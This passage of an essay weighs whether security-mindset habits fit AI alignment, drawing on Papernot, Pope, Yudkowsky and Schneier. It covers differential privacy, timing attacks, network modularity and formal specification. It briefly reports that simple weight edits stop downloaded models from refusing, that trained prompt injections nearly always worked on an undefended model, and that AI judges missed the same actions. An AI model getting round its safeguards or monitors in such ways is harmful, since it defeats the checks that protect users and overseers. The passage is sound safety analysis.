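Privacy is the best case for the second premise. Papernot uses the definition of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the result of training. Let M be the training procedure, and let d and d′ be two sets of data that differ in one record. For every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(d) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) is in S]

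If ε is 0.1, changing one patient's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105. The definition makes no assumptions about the attacker, so the guarantee also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

Neural networks have no comparable definition of correct behaviour. Papernot's informal definition is that a model should solve its task and do nothing else, but nobody knows how to state this precisely. The lack of a precise specification also makes it hard to call an adversarial example a bug.

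Specifications for ordinary software can have gaps too. In an example from Arbital, a programmer proves that a program answers "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to any other. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer. The program checks each guess one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker can use these delays to find the password one letter at a time. For a password of 20 lowercase letters, this takes at most 520 different guesses, each repeated many times to average out other delays, instead of up to 2 × 10^28.

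A programmer can fix a timing leak by making every comparison take the same time. A neural network's developers can add a missing requirement to a policy, but they have no way to change the weights that guarantees the network will meet it.

Pope questions whether developers need an exact specification at all. He argues that it is easier to train a model towards goals with many examples, such as following instructions, than towards one narrow, precisely defined goal. He jokes about a parenting book that promises to "provably ensure" that children have exactly the goals their parents intend. The comparison with parenting is useful for thinking about how values develop, but less useful for deployment, because strangers can't copy a child and test millions of sentences on the copies.

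*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance", a standard between a formal specification and good character. People can apply this standard to individual answers, but software can't check it the way it checks a file permission. Williams-King and colleagues face a similar difficulty with their proofs of harmlessness, because the most important theorems involve human intentions, which are hard to formalise. Some of the work they recommend therefore estimates the probability of harm instead of trying to rule it out.

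### Whether parts can have boundaries and rights

McGraw and colleagues recommend dividing a system into components because it is easier to decide which privileges a small component needs. Developers can divide the pipeline around a network this way, but Papernot describes a difficulty inside the network itself. Software testers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. A typical neural network does mostly matrix calculations, so processing a single input runs nearly every line of its code. Testers therefore can't infer much from full coverage about which learned behaviours their tests have reached. Researchers have tried counting strongly active neurons instead, but what a network has learned depends on combinations of neurons.

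Pope calls networks "internally modular by default" because swapping two nearby transformer layers causes little loss of performance. Security engineers need a different kind of modularity, in which components have separate jobs. Swapping Dovecot's login process with its mail process would break the server because neither can do the other's job. If two layers can be swapped, their jobs probably overlap, which makes it harder to give them different rights.

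Supporters of the third premise can reply that developers don't have to accept the parts that ordinary training produces. Gradient routing and separate adapters create parts that developers can remove or switch off. But these methods don't contain an attack on a part in use.

Some security advice doesn't depend on dividing a system into parts. In the MIRI dialogue, a philanthropist suggests protecting a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere. A security expert objects that the computer must be able to decrypt the file, so an attacker might trick it into doing so. The expert would store only a one-way hash of each password, which is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever a user types and compares it with the stored hash, so it never has to store the password.

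Training a model to refuse is like hiding a password file, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data is more like storing only password hashes, because an attacker who gets past every refusal can extract much less. The comparison has limits, because a filtered model can still reason about dangerous facts that a user supplies.

### Whether security habits predict what will work

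Yudkowsky and Pope draw opposite conclusions from the novelty of AI. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) treats security thinking as especially important for systems so new that their builders have to invent their own best practices. Pope thinks the novelty is a reason to distrust intuitions from other fields. He compares machine learning to quantum mechanics, where thinking in terms of bouncing balls misleads people. The table gives some of his examples.

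| What often works in machine learning | What happens in another field |
| --- | --- |
| Swapping nearby layers | Swapping steps in a cryptographic protocol usually makes it fail |
| Adding the weight changes from several rounds of fine-tuning | Adding random pieces to a cipher can make it insecure |
| Joining parts of different models without retraining | Switching encryption algorithms halfway through a message fails |
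| Doubling the size of a model | Doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks can make it explode |

These examples show that engineers can change a network more freely than a cipher, but not that the changed network is secure, because they measure performance on ordinary inputs. A network can tolerate many random changes and still fail after a few chosen ones. Easy editing also helps attackers, who can stop a downloaded model from refusing requests by making a simple change to its weights. Pope adds that larger models are more robust, but in later experiments with attacks this was true only for some tasks and model families.

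Pope and Yudkowsky also mean different things by a security mindset. Pope means the belief that intuitions from computer security predict which alignment research will succeed. Yudkowsky means a way of finding the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and removing as many as possible. Pope's examples count more against that belief than against Yudkowsky's method. A researcher can accept that a network's layers are interchangeable and still ask what would happen if an attacker chose how to rearrange them.

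Some of Yudkowsky's specific advice has held up well. The expert in the dialogue argues that seven hidden keys are hardly safer than two, because an attacker who finds the first two has probably found a way to get the rest. This warning fits Yang's AI judges, which tended to miss the same actions.

But security doesn't offer one consistent set of habits. MIRI recommends a main line of defense that engineers expect to hold on its own, with other defenses behind it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* treats detection as more important than prevention. McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that their principles sometimes conflict, for example when adding a layer of defense makes a system more complicated. Developers therefore need evidence about networks to decide which habit to follow.

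### Rigid programs and tolerant networks

The online discussion *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* contains a more general version of Pope's objection. One participant describes ordinary programs as "rigid systems with narrow targets" and argues that AI is much less rigid. A small mistake can stop a program from running, but a chat model can usually understand a misspelled request.

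Another participant replied that tolerance of mistakes has not made networks robust to attack. Small changes still fool image classifiers, and simple strategies beat superhuman Go programs. The response was that none of these failures is misalignment, except perhaps prompt injection, which OpenAI seemed to be solving with ordinary engineering. That view of prompt injection was too optimistic. In 2026, a trained attacker's injections still nearly always worked on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B when the model had no added defense.

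The two sides are partly answering different questions. A system is useful if it can handle ordinary variation, but an attacker looks for the cases it can't handle. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* makes this distinction and adds that small improvements in understanding a system don't necessarily make it more secure. A vulnerable network also need not have harmful aims. Evidence that attackers can fool a model supports using security methods against those attackers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether training will produce an AI that seeks to harm people.

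### The missing mathematical footing

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer whose writing helped popularise the term "security mindset", sees both a similarity and a difference between machine learning and cryptography. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, first printed in 2020 and reposted in 2023, he argues that attackers will mostly go through the ordinary software around a model. Someone who wants an image classifier to call a turtle a gun could make a turtle that fools it, but breaking into the computer and swapping the labels would be easier. Attackers likewise tend to bypass encryption instead of breaking it.

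Schneier writes that the comparison "only goes so far" because machine learning is nowhere near as mathematically sound as cryptography, and he describes the field as a poorly understood pile of quick fixes. An attacker who targets the model itself can also work through the system's normal interface, and may find it easier to attack many targets this way than by hacking computers one at a time. Schneier wrote this before ChatGPT gave the public an easy way to attack a large model by typing. Jailbreaks need no flaw in the surrounding software.

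Papernot suggests, more hopefully, that a network might be easier to specify formally than an ordinary program because it is largely mathematical. Cryptography advanced after researchers defined exactly what an attacker can do and what counts as success. But the equations for calculating a network's output don't explain how it will behave on new inputs, and Papernot identifies the lack of precise results about this as the main obstacle. Cryptographers can often show that breaking a cipher would require solving a particular mathematical problem, but developers usually can't show the same for jailbreaking a model.

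Schneier expected the science of machine learning security to settle down as cryptography had, leaving the surrounding software as the weakest link. Security experience also gives reasons for doubt. *Security Mindset*, by a practitioner who began working in the field in 2000, describes a client that blocked each year's attack text with a more complicated filter and was vulnerable again the next year. The practitioner eventually found scalable ways to prevent about 80 percent of web application vulnerabilities, usually by making it impossible for programmers to introduce them. One was to deny programmers direct control of memory, but the practitioner doubts most AI researchers would accept such restrictions.

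Even so, in the discussion *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, the same practitioner later called alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" and could imagine people solving it before software security. This is a significant concession, because the original post had described software security as probably far easier.

The use of analogy remains controversial. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on parables and vague theory instead of evidence. The criticism is of predictions of catastrophe, not of security methods for existing models, which researchers can test by attacking those models. They can't yet run the same test on a superintelligent AI.
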